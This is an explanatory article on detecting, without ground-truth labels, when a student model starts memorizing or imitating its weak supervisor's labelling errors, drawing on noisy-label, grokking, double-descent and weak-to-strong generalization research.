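# Detecting without ground truth when a model starts to memorize its supervisor's mistakes

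## What it means to memorize a supervisor's mistakes

In supervised learning, a model learns a task from labeled examples, such as photographs labeled with the name of the animal in them, or pairs of chatbot answers with the better one marked. The labels come from a supervisor, which may be a crowd of paid annotators, a specialist or another model. Supervisors make mistakes, and Song, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, cite estimates that 8.0% to 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong. A student, meaning the model that learns from these labels, often becomes more accurate than its supervisor at first, then gets worse as it learns the supervisor's errors along with the task. Whoever trains the student would like to stop when it is most accurate. They could find that point by comparing its answers with correct ones, but if they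 had many correct answers, they would already have trained on them.

In an invented example, a small model labels 10,000 photographs of ten kinds of animal and gets 6,000 right. A larger model then trains on these labels. After a while, it names the animal correctly in 75% of new photographs, compared with 60% for its supervisor, and agrees with the supervisor's labels on 65% of the training photographs. With further training, that agreement rises to 90%, so the larger model is still improving by the measure that training optimizes, but its accuracy on new photographs drops to 66%. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) describes this pattern as common in networks that learn from faulty labels, with the error on new examples first falling and then rising.

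The supervisor's labels, right or wrong, are called *weak labels*, and the correct labels are called the *ground truth*. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* cautions that ground truth can itself be faulty, for example when the label is a matter of opinion and two raters use different standards.

Researchers at OpenAI gave the problem a second setting besides careless annotation. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models to supervise much larger ones, as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They score the result by the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

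$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{student trained on ground truth} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Each term measures performance on the true task, such as accuracy on new examples. If the supervisor reaches 60%, and the student reaches 75% after training on weak labels but would reach 90% after training on ground truth, then PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A value of 1 means the student does as well with weak labels as it would with ground truth, 0 means it does no better than its supervisor, and a negative value means it does worse. In the animal example, the later checkpoint, at 66%, has a PGR of 0.2, so training too long lowered PGR by 0.3. Small changes in accuracy have a large effect on PGR when the supervisor is nearly as good as the student would be after training on ground truth. If that gap is four percentage points, a one-point change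 in the weakly trained student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.25.

### Training, and when to stop it

A neural network's output depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. A loss function measures how far the network's prediction for an example lies from the label. Gradient descent takes a small batch of examples, works out in which direction to nudge each weight so that the average loss on the batch falls, makes the nudge and moves on to another batch. In the notation of Song and colleagues, one such step is

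$$\Theta_{t+1} = \Theta_t - \eta \, \nabla \frac{1}{|B_t|} \sum_{(x,\tilde y) \in B_t} \ell\big(f(x;\Theta_t), \tilde y\big)$$

where Θ stands for the weights, *B* for the batch, ℓ for the loss and η for the size of the step. The label in the formula, ỹ, is whatever the supervisor supplied. The correct label *y* appears nowhere, so a wrong label pulls on the weights by the same mechanism as a right one.

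An *epoch* is one full pass through the training examples. With 10,000 photographs in batches of 50, an epoch takes 200 steps. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the student saved during training, so that the trainer can return to that version later.

*Early stopping* means ending training, or returning to an earlier checkpoint, before performance on the true task declines. The usual procedure is to set aside some labelled examples as a *validation set*, on which the student never trains. The standard rule, given in the textbook chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning* from Dive into Deep Learning, is to check the validation error after each epoch and stop once it has not fallen by more than a small amount for a set number of epochs, called the patience. The chapter calls early stopping crucial when labels are noisy and of little use when they are clean and the classes are separable.

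However, validation error stands in for error on the true task only if the validation labels describe the true task, and a validation set drawn from the same supervisor has the same faults as the training set. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) illustrates this with a model that predicts a number. Suppose every target in the training and validation sets is too high by a small random amount. The model learns to answer slightly too high, and the validation error gives no reason to stop because the validation targets are too high as well.

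In another of their examples, a web search for chihuahuas returns eight images, all labeled "chihuahua", but four of them show muffins. A classifier that recognizes every real chihuahua and rejects every muffin is 100% accurate against the truth and 50% accurate against the labels. One that always answers "chihuahua" is 50% accurate against the truth and 100% accurate against the labels. A constant gap between the two accuracies wouldn't harm a stopping rule, which only has to find the student's best checkpoint. The gap does harm when the two accuracies rank the checkpoints differently, which depends a good deal on what kinds of mistakes the supervisor makes and how the student learns them.

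### Memorization and imitation

A student model can learn a wrong label in two ways. One is *memorization*, which means fitting the wrong labels of particular training examples without carrying the errors over to new ones. Suppose one photograph of a horse is accidentally labeled "frog". With enough training, the student may answer "frog" for this photograph because of some incidental detail in its background or lighting, while still recognizing other horses. The literature uses the term loosely. Yuan and colleagues note that memorization has no formal definition and take it to mean fitting the assigned label of each particular instance, which would include correct labels too.

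If the supervisor regularly labels wolves as dogs, a student trained on these labels can learn to do the same, and will then call a new wolf a dog even though it was never given a label for that wolf. This is *imitation*, which means learning a rule that also predicts the supervisor's errors on new examples. Burns and colleagues describe it as predicting how the supervisor would have classified each example. They connect it with an older worry in alignment theory that a very capable model under human supervision might learn to say what a human would say instead of giving its own best answer.

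Memorization can be measured directly on the training examples. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, sort the wrongly labelled training examples by whether the student predicts the true class, the wrong label the example was given, or another class. The *memorized fraction* is the share for which the student predicts the given label. In the animal photographs, 4,000 labels are wrong. If the student at the good checkpoint predicts the true animal for 2,000 of these photographs, the given label for 1,000 and a third animal for the other 1,000, the memorized fraction is 0.25. If it later predicts the given label for 3,100, the fraction is 0.775.

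Despite its name, the memorized fraction includes both memorization and imitation. A student that answers "dog" for a training wolf labelled "dog" raises the fraction whether it has stored that one picture or learned the supervisor's general habit of calling wolves dogs. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the student makes the same errors as the supervisor on new examples. Both the fraction and this check require ground truth, because both start by identifying the supervisor's mistakes. Researchers can make these measurements, usually because they hold back the correct labels or corrupted the labels themselves, but a stopping rule without ground truth cannot use them.

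Networks also need many steps to fit arbitrary labels one by one, whereas imitation needs no repeated examples, since each new wolf labeled "dog" is further evidence for the same rule. Burns and colleagues therefore expect that a student may overfit to its supervisor's errors within the first epoch. With unlimited data, they argue, plain training on weak labels should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. A rule that evaluates the student only once per epoch could miss its peak performance.

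Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse a simple model in which this can be written down. The student predicts a number and trains on the supervisor's outputs over the whole distribution of inputs, so there is no list of training examples for it to memorize. After training for a time *t* its prediction is

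$$f_t(x) = \sum_i \big(1 - e^{-\psi_i t}\big)\, c_i\, e_i(x)$$

Here the functions $e_i$ are basic patterns that combine to form any function the student can learn, $c_i$ is the amount of pattern *i* in the supervisor's answers, and $\psi_i$ is how fast the student learns that pattern. At the start, every bracket is zero and the student predicts zero. As *t* grows, every bracket approaches one and the student comes to reproduce the supervisor's answers, including the errors. In between, it has learned the fast patterns but little of the slow ones. If the truth lies mainly in the fast patterns and much of the supervisor's error lies in the slow ones, a student that stops training in this interval is more accurate than its supervisor.

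It is less clear how far this applies to ordinary training on a fixed set of examples. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), another theoretical paper, points out that early stopping is essential in analyses of this type because the student trains on the entire population of weak labels. In the paper's own setting, which has a finite training set, a student can beat its supervisor without stopping early.

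### Kinds of label error

The pattern of the errors is the first thing that determines which of the two processes a student follows. Song and colleagues describe the simpler patterns with a table of probabilities, in which $T_{ij}$ is the chance that the supervisor assigns label *j* to an example whose true class is *i*.

With *symmetric noise*, the supervisor mislabels every example with the same probability τ and chooses among the wrong classes at random. With *c* classes, each wrong label has probability τ/(*c* − 1). If the error rate is 40% and there are ten kinds of animal, a photograph of a wolf has a 60% chance of being labeled "wolf" and about a 4.4% chance of getting each of the other nine labels. Nothing in a photograph indicates whether its label is wrong, so the student can memorize these errors but can't learn a rule that predicts them.

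*Class-dependent* errors favour some confusions over others. For example, a supervisor might label wolves as dogs far more often than as fish, but every wolf is equally likely to be mislabelled. When errors are *input-dependent*, the risk also varies by example. The supervisor may recognize a wolf in a forest but call it a dog when it stands on a lawn. Burns and colleagues place their supervising models' mistakes in this second group and consider them much harder to deal with than uniform noise. Most of the methods in the survey by Song and colleagues, however, assume that the risk of error depends only on the true class. Much of the evidence on learning from faulty labels therefore concerns errors that are easier to handle than a weak supervisor's.

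Toner and Storkey add a distinction that applies to all these types. Label errors are *class-preserving* if, for every input, the label the supervisor is most likely to give is still the most likely true class. If 30% of wolves get the label "dog" at random, the best guess at a wolf's label is still "wolf", and a student that predicts labels as well as possible will be right about wolves. If 60% do, the best guess is "dog". With ten classes, symmetric noise is class-preserving at any rate below 90%.

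The property is hard to reconcile with a supervisor that is itself a model with fixed weights. Such a supervisor gives the same photograph the same label every time, so wherever it is wrong, its most likely label is the wrong one. The student may still avoid copying a mistake if it cannot learn the rule behind it. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) summarizes the theory as saying that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. A *predictable error* is a supervisor error that the student can predict from the input using a rule it can learn. These errors cause most of the trouble for stopping rules.

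### What a stopping rule may look at

Proposed methods for finding the turning point need different amounts of information. Those that need the least use only the student and its training set. They track the loss on the training labels, the student's confidence, the number of predictions that change from one epoch to the next, or the student's internal activity. One of them, Label Wave by Yuan and colleagues, tracks changes in the student's predictions on the training examples and needs no held-out data.

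Other rules also use held-out weak labels, which are supervisor labels that the student does not train on. Toner and Storkey's method monitors accuracy on such a set. Holding out labels leaves a smaller training set, but it makes it possible to check whether what the student has learned carries over to new inputs. Imitated errors carry over and raise the student's accuracy on the held-out weak labels, while memorized errors do neither.

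A signal is *label-free* if computing it requires no ground truth. The supervisor's labels are not ground truth, so rules that use held-out weak labels are label-free, as are rules that use only the training set.

The most demanding rules use *trusted labels*, ground-truth labels that someone obtains for chosen examples, perhaps by paying a specialist or running a slow test. Li and Cai call them anchors. Trusted labels can expose errors that the supervisor and student share, which checking whether the two agree cannot do. But Burns and colleagues note that there will be no ground truth to collect for tasks that people cannot evaluate.

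## Why networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones

Most label-free stopping rules rely on the tendency of networks to fit correct labels before wrong ones. For a while, the student has learned much of the task but few of its supervisor's mistakes. There is a good explanation for this, but it holds only under certain conditions. On some tasks the order reverses, and on others the student memorizes every wrong label without getting worse.

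### The early experiments

A modern network has enough capacity to memorize every mistake in its training set. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced all the labels in two standard image collections with random ones and trained ordinary image networks on them. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the networks fitted nearly all the random labels. On ImageNet, with about a million images and 1,000 categories, one network fitted 95.2% of them. Training took longer than on the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. Limited capacity therefore doesn't explain why networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones.

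Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tracked how networks change during training. They gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images and found that validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as it fitted the rest. They also found that imperceptible changes to an image flipped the network's prediction far more often once it began fitting the random labels, which suggests that fitting them required a more complex rule. They then trained 100 networks for one epoch each, from different random starting points. With real data, the networks consistently got many of the same images right and many of the same ones wrong. With random data, the images differed much less in how often they were classified correctly, as expected if they share no pattern that some fit better than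 others.

Liu and colleagues flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, trained a 34-layer network, and tracked its predictions on the wrongly labelled images. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of these images, and only later switched to the labels it had been given. They also proved that a linear classifier goes through the same two phases when separating two clouds of points in a high-dimensional space. The proof depends on the size of each example's contribution to the gradient, which is proportional to the difference between the predicted probability and the label.

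Suppose a two-class training set has 800 correctly labelled examples and 200 wrongly labelled ones. At the start, the model gives each class a probability of 0.5, so every example pushes on the weights with a force of 0.5. The correct labels contribute 400 in total and the wrong ones 100, so the weights move towards predicting the true class. Later, the model gives the true class a probability of 0.95 on every example. Each correctly labelled example now pushes with a force of only 0.05, for a total of 40, while each wrongly labelled one pushes with 0.95, for a total of 190. The correct labels have little influence left because the model has already learned them, and most of the remaining reduction in training loss would come from memorizing the mistakes.

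### Shared directions and scattered ones

This explains the majority's head start but not how long it lasts. To understand the duration, it helps to look at how a weight update made for one example affects the others.

Photographs of horses share many features, so when a student adjusts its weights to label one of them "horse", its answers on the others also shift toward "horse". When most of the photographs carry that label, these adjustments add up. Wrong labels scattered at random do not reinforce each other in this way. If one horse is labelled "frog" and another "truck", the adjustments conflict on the features the two photographs share. To fit both labels, the student must use details that distinguish each photograph from all the other horses, and each of these details is supported by only one example.

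In a linear model trained with a squared loss, this can be written exactly. List the errors on all the training examples, meaning each label minus the current prediction. Any such list is a sum of basic patterns of error, called directions. One direction might be "too low on all the horses", another "too low on this one horse and slightly too high on the rest". Each direction *i* has a strength λᵢ, which is large when many examples share the features that would correct it. After *t* steps of gradient descent with step size η, the part of the error that lies in direction *i* is

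$$r_i(t) = (1 - \eta\lambda_i)^t \, r_i(0)$$

With η = 0.5, each step reduces the error by 50% in a strong direction (λ = 1) and by 0.5% in a weak one (λ = 0.01).

| Steps | Error left, λ = 1 | Error left, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 100 | almost none | 61% |
| 1,000 | almost none | 0.7% |

If the true task lies in the strong direction and the mistakes in the weak one, a student that stops after 10 steps has learned the task and hardly any of the mistakes, while one that stops after 1,000 steps has learned both. Oliveira and Paquette's model of weak-to-strong training has the same form, with an exponential in place of the power.

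An invented example with 100 photographs of horses shows how the turn happens. Let the label +1 stand for "horse" and −1 for "frog", and let 80 of the photographs have the label +1 and 20 the label −1. What all 100 have in common lies in the strong direction, and the average label is 0.6, so within a few steps the student predicts about 0.6 for each of them. That counts as "horse", which is correct even for the 20 mislabelled ones. To reach −1 on those, the student must move another 1.6 downwards along the weak directions. Its prediction for a mislabelled horse after *t* steps is

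$$0.6\,(1 - 0.5^t) - 1.6\,(1 - 0.995^t)$$

This value is 0.52 after 10 steps, passes zero at about step 94, and reaches −0.99 by step 1,000. The memorized fraction goes from 0 to 1 at step 94. If 60 of the 100 horses had carried the label "frog", the average label would have been −0.2, and the student would have called all of them frogs from the start.

The formula applies to correct and wrong labels alike, so the order in which the network fits them depends entirely on which directions the errors lie in. The argument assumes that the true task lies mainly in strong directions and the supervisor's mistakes mainly in weak ones. This assumption holds fairly well for random mistakes, but not for predictable ones, such as labeling every wolf on a lawn a dog.

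The argument also doesn't show that memorization lowers accuracy on new photographs. Suppose a new horse resembles the 100 only in what they all have in common. The student's prediction for it settles at about 0.59 and stays there, even after the student has memorized all 20 wrong labels, because the weak directions in this example involve only the peculiarities of particular training photographs. Memorization lowers accuracy on new examples only to the extent that the details a student uses to fit the wrong labels also appear in those examples.

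### A theorem for a small network

In a network with hidden layers, the directions and their strengths can change during training, so the formula no longer holds exactly. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. They assume that

- the inputs form tight clusters of roughly equal size, and all inputs in a cluster have the same true label;
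- no more than a fraction ρ of the labels in any cluster are wrong;
- the classes are numbers between −1 and 1 that lie at least δ apart, and ρ is at most δ/8;
- the hidden layer is wide enough, its weights start at random, and only these weights train, on a squared loss over the full training set.

Under these assumptions, the network very probably gives the true label for every input near a cluster's center after a number of steps at most on the order of the number of clusters. This includes training examples whose labels are wrong. The proof follows the reasoning above, because the error from not having learned the task yet lies in strong directions and the error from wrong labels lies in weak ones. Li and colleagues add that for the network to give different answers to two nearly identical inputs, its weights must move far from where they started, and the closer the inputs are, the farther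 the weights must move.

The theorem allows only a low error rate. With two classes at −1 and 1, δ is 2 and up to 25% of the labels in each cluster may be wrong. Ten classes can be at most 2/9 apart, which lowers the limit to 2.8%. Liu and colleagues saw early learning with 40% of the labels wrong, so the limit is much stricter than practice requires. The wrong labels within a cluster need not be random, but they must be a small minority in *every* cluster. If a supervisor mislabels 5% of all photographs, and these make up one whole cluster, the theorem gives no guarantee for that cluster.

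Li and colleagues also checked whether a real network has a few strong directions and many weak ones. They took 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and automobiles and computed how the network's output on each one responds to each weight. Only 10 to 20 of the resulting singular values, whose squares play the role of λ, were more than a tenth of the largest. Errors in the thousands of other directions therefore shrank at less than a hundredth of the top rate. The pattern was similar before and after training. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) cites earlier analysis which found that deep networks without nonlinearities also learn the strongest patterns first and the noisy ones late.

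### Correct sums before memorized ones

These results come from image classifiers and simplified models. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) looked for the same order in small language models and examined how the models store a wrong answer. For their main task, adding two four-digit numbers, they trained a four-layer model from scratch on 40,000 sums, 5% of which had wrong answers. Each wrong answer was random, except that each of its four digits had to differ from the correct one. For example, the training data might include 3012 + 2473 = 7143, when the correct sum is 5485. The model can only memorize such an answer because no rule of addition produces it.

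The researchers scored the first digit of each answer, because it largely determines whether the model gives the correct sum or the memorized one. By step 4,000 the model had seen each wrongly labelled training sum about 200 times, always with the wrong answer, yet it gave the correct first digit for nearly all of them. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong answers, and by the end of training it reproduced almost all of them. Before the switch, its accuracy against the correct answers was nearly the same on the wrongly labelled sums as on new sums.

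A second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which the model can answer by combining two facts from its training data. The model again gave correct answers before it learned the wrong labels, though it never answered all of the wrongly labelled questions correctly.

Du and colleagues then asked whether a model that has memorized a wrong answer still works out the right one. They decoded the addition model's intermediate layers as if each were the last, a technique called the logit lens. On memorized sums, one of the later layers yielded the correct first digit about 50% of the time and the memorized one about 10%. By the final layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. The model was still computing the correct answer and then overwriting it. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the model completed the correct sum almost every time.

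In the question task, memorization depended on the correct reasoning. To answer the question about Adam correctly, a model has to identify his mentor, but it does not need to do so to recite a memorized name. Du and colleagues nevertheless found that erasing the mentor's identity from the model's internal activity made it worse at recalling memorized answers, though this harmed correct reasoning on new questions more. The parts of the network that mattered for correct answers were largely a subset of those that mattered for memorized ones. Disabling individual attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, only partly weakened recall. This suggests that the model assembles a wrong answer from many small contributions rather than retrieving it from a single place.

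For addition, Du and colleagues traced some of these contributions to individual neurons. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The model had memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is actually 7564. On this problem alone, the neuron's activity fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterwards. Its response to other problems became noisier but kept its overall shape. Du and colleagues call such local exceptions "outlier heuristics". When they replaced the activity of neurons in the trained model with activity from a checkpoint saved before memorization, the model lost much of its memory for wrong answers but could still solve new addition problems.

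These exceptions were so local that the finished model was still nearly perfect on new sums, even after memorizing the wrong answers. The model learned in the expected order, but its accuracy on new sums hardly declined, so a stopping rule would have had little effect. Error rates in the experiments were only 2% to 10%, and Du and colleagues expect accuracy on new examples to collapse eventually as the rate rises. Their models were also small, although a language model with half a billion parameters, retrained from scratch on the addition task, showed the same sequence of correct and memorized answers across its layers.

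### Arithmetic in which the wrong labels come first

The order reverses in another kind of arithmetic, addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to zero after 112. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on half of the 12,769 possible sums, with a share of the answers replaced by random wrong ones. From the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong answers faster than the correct ones. This happened with several training algorithms and in small and large networks, and the gap was wider when fewer labels were wrong. The networks soon fitted their whole training set, but their accuracy on new sums improved only much later.

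Liu and Lu trace the reversal of the usual order to the first updates. Correct and wrong labels then pull the weights in partly opposite directions, but the loss decreases for both, and it decreases faster per example for the wrong ones. Their networks also trained on the full training set at every step, so each wrong label contributed to every update. They argue that the effect should weaken or disappear with small batches, because an update that helps memorize the wrong labels in one batch does little to help memorize those in the next.

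They looked for the same reversal in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 5% of the labels wrong. After one epoch, the network's predictions matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones. Guessing among ten digits would match 10%, so the early lead reflects an unusually poor start on the correct labels more than memorization. The usual order returned after the second epoch, when the predictions matched 6.5% of the wrong labels and 46.3% of the correct ones. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026), which also uses MNIST, describes this order as common when some of the labels are wrong.

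The modular sums are therefore the more serious exception. They probably behave differently from the four-digit sums because the numbers are encoded differently. Du and colleagues' model receives digits, so all sums of the form 3,••• + 2,••• share their leading digits, which are enough for a good guess at the first digit of the answer. In Liu and Lu's networks, each number from 0 to 112 is a separate symbol, and the input doesn't show that 57 is close to 58. Until the network has learned how the symbols relate, a correct sum helps it with other sums barely more than a wrong one does. In the terms used above, the true task does not yet lie in a strong direction. This explanation remains a conjecture, because the two studies also differ in batch size, architecture and error rate.

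The networks did eventually learn the rule, even when their answers didn't show it. Networks that solve modular addition represent numbers as waves, so Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron. After this filtering, networks trained with 80% wrong labels were almost perfect on new sums. They could still learn the rule because the wrong labels were spread over 112 alternatives, which left the correct answer as by far the most common label for its sum. But the filter requires knowing what the solution looks like. When Liu and Lu instead selected useful neurons by a general measure of their strength, accuracy improved much less.

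### Improvement after the apparent end

The late rise in accuracy on modular sums is an example of *grokking*, in which a network fits its training set and starts to do well on new examples only long afterwards. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*, using small sets of arithmetic-like problems with correct labels. Accuracy on new examples could rise from chance to 100% well after the network had overfitted. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also induced grokking on images, text and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic. They attribute it to the size of the weights. A network with large weights can fit the training set, but its test error is low only when the weights are of moderate size.

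In grokking, a network generalizes long after it memorizes its training data, so a student is not always at its best before it memorizes. In Liu and Lu's experiments, stopping training as soon as the network began to fit wrong labels would have left a network that had learned almost nothing about modular addition. A patience rule could also stop training too early, even with clean labels, because the validation error may not improve for thousands of epochs before it falls.

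Another difficulty is epoch-wise double descent, in which the test error falls, rises as the student fits wrong labels, and then falls again as training continues. A rule that stops at the first rise will always choose the first low point, but the second can be better, depending on the labels and the network. In *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021), test error kept falling when all the labels were correct. In wide networks with 10% random labels, it fell, rose and fell again, and the first low point was the better one. With between 2.5% and 5% random labels, the same networks did best at the end of training. A trainer who does not know the supervisor's error rate cannot tell which case applies.

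Researchers disagree about which networks show the second fall in error. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022), image networks trained with 20% wrong labels showed it only above a certain width. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) reports it in networks both with and without enough parameters to fit all the training data. The paper explains the error as the sum of two U-shaped curves that reach their low points at different times, so one part of what the network learns is already overfitting while another is still improving. Wrong labels seem to matter in most of the reported cases, and in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), correcting them removed both the second fall and the rise before it.

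Some networks lose little or no accuracy when they memorize wrong labels. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained image networks to tell 2,800 cats from 2,800 dogs and added 1,400 photographs of automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Small or shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorized the automobiles. Large, deep networks reached their best accuracy only after fitting every random label, and lost little or none of it afterwards. The same thing happened when the randomly labelled photographs were of cats and dogs. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová propose that, in image classification, large and accurate networks gain nothing from early stopping even when many labels are random.

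They support this with a model they can solve exactly. One component learns the rule common to all examples, and another can fit a single example with almost no effect on the answers to others, much like the weak directions in the example of the 100 horses. If the second component is too weak, the model has to distort the common rule to fit the random labels, and early stopping is necessary. If it is stronger, accuracy improves until the model has fitted every label. The theory doesn't explain how a deep network comes to have such a component, and the proposal may not hold for all large networks. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, saw a clear rise in test error with an 18-layer residual network.

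### When the order holds

Students can fit correct labels before wrong ones without getting worse when they later fit the wrong ones. This happened with the four-digit sums and with the large networks that classified cats and dogs.

The most important condition for a student to fit correct labels first is that they outnumber any particular wrong label among examples the student treats as similar. An overall majority is not enough, because a supervisor can be right 90% of the time and still mislabel nearly every wolf on a lawn. The wrong labels must also not follow a common pattern that the student could learn as quickly as the task. Symmetric noise meets both conditions in most of the experiments above because the researchers added the errors at random.

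For the student to fit correct labels first, it must also be able to make early progress on the true task. It usually can with photographs and digits, because similar inputs usually have similar answers. With arbitrary symbols, it may have to memorize for a long time before it finds the rule. Pretraining should help, because it gives the student useful features before it sees any of the supervisor's labels. But it may equally help the student learn the supervisor's mistakes, because a weak model's errors, unlike random ones, often share features that the student can recognize.

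## How much a perfectly timed stop would gain under a weak supervisor

Finding the turning point is worthwhile only if training past it substantially lowers accuracy. Researchers can measure this drop when they have the ground truth and withhold it from the student. They use the ground truth to pick the best checkpoint, then compare that checkpoint with the one a trainer without ground truth would have kept. Burns and colleagues did this for language models that learned from smaller ones, and the best checkpoint typically gained 5 to 15 points of PGR (one point is 0.01).

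### The experiments

The models came from the GPT-4 family and had been pretrained only to predict text. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. For each task, a small model trained on the ground truth for half the examples and then labelled the other half. A larger model then trained on those labels.

Burns and colleagues used three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as common sense and ethics, which they converted into yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move. The third was *reward modelling*, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers a person preferred. A reward model scores each answer and turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Developers then use the scores to train the chatbot, but Burns and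 colleagues left out that step and measured only how often the reward model predicted the preference correctly.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin depended on the task. On the language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. In chess, PGR ranged from about zero with the smallest supervisors to more than 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modelling, it was usually around 0.1 and rarely above 0.2.

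### The gain from stopping on ground truth

In reward modelling, the students trained for a single epoch. A student's accuracy on the true preferences typically rose until the end if it was not much larger than its supervisor, but often peaked well before then if it was far larger. Stopping at the peak would have added about 5 points of PGR.

A decline within a single epoch suggests imitation more than memorization. This isn't quite conclusive, because the dataset pairs up several answers to each conversation, so the same text can appear in more than one comparison.

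On the language tasks, where students trained for two epochs, the best checkpoint was about 15 points of PGR better than the last one. Burns and colleagues also tried stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels, which requires no ground truth. The best checkpoint was about 10 points better than the one this rule chose, so the rule recovered roughly a third of what a perfect stop would have gained. These figures compare medians over many pairs of models, so the gain for a particular pair could be much larger or close to zero.

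If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and a student trained on ground truth is right 90% of the time, 10 points of PGR equal three percentage points of accuracy. If the supervisor is right 80% of the time instead, 10 points of PGR equal one percentage point.

The measured gains are probably a little too high. Burns and colleagues point out that accuracy measurements are noisy, and the checkpoint with the best score tends to be one whose score is too high by chance. Suppose a student's real accuracy stays the same over ten checkpoints, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. On average, the highest of the ten measurements will be almost half a point above the last. If the gap between supervisor and ceiling is ten percentage points, that amounts to nearly 5 points of PGR. The noise in the actual experiments may have been smaller, since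 checkpoints tested on the same questions share some of their random error, and Burns and colleagues describe the effect as slight.

In reward modelling, a gain of 5 points is large compared with a typical PGR of 0.1, but it leaves most of the gap open. Burns and colleagues got further by first training the models on the text of the reward-modelling data, without the preferences. The benefits of this step and a perfect stop added up, and together they brought reward modelling to about the level of the other two tasks.

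The gains could be larger when the supervisors are people. Burns and colleagues suspect that their students learned little during pretraining that would help them imitate a small language model. A future model will probably know a lot about how people judge things, including the mistakes they make, so it might pick up a human supervisor's errors more easily.

### A loss that makes the timing matter less

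Instead of stopping at a better moment, a trainer can change what the student is trained to do. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the weak label:

$$L_{\text{conf}}(f) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability the student gives to "yes", and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's probability, which serves as the weak label. CE is the cross-entropy, a loss that is smallest when the student's probability equals the target. The last term, $\hat f_t(x)$, is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 if its probability is above a threshold *t* and to 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much this answer counts.

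The formula is equivalent to ordinary training on a mixed label, $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f_t(x)$. Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, while the student gives it 0.9. In ordinary training the target is 0.3, which pushes the student toward "no". With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which still favors "yes".

α starts at zero and rises over the first 20% of training steps to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The student learns from the supervisor alone at first and then increasingly from its own answers. The method relies on the same early period as early stopping, because the student's answers need to be mostly right by the time they start to count. If the student is confidently wrong by then, the extra term reinforces the mistake.

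The researchers set the threshold *t* so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". This assumes the two answers are equally common, which was true of these datasets because the researchers had balanced them. They consider the procedure practical only for tasks with few classes.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, though it made smaller students slightly worse. It also reduced the benefit of a perfect stop. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, stopping on ground truth instead of weak labels raised PGR by about 15 points under ordinary training, but by only about 5 under the confidence loss. A trainer who can use this loss therefore has much less to gain from a better stopping rule, at least on yes-or-no language tasks with a very large student.

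### Later experiments

The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with openly available models, using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It trained the students for up to three epochs and used held-out weak labels to decide when to stop. All the models were almost perfect on four of the 25 datasets, and the student beat its supervisor on each of the other 21.

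The confidence loss did better than the ordinary loss on 16 of those 21 datasets, but the average improvement was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.135 in one test and 0.079 in another). This is consistent with the earlier result, since Burns and colleagues also saw little effect when the student was only moderately larger than its supervisor.

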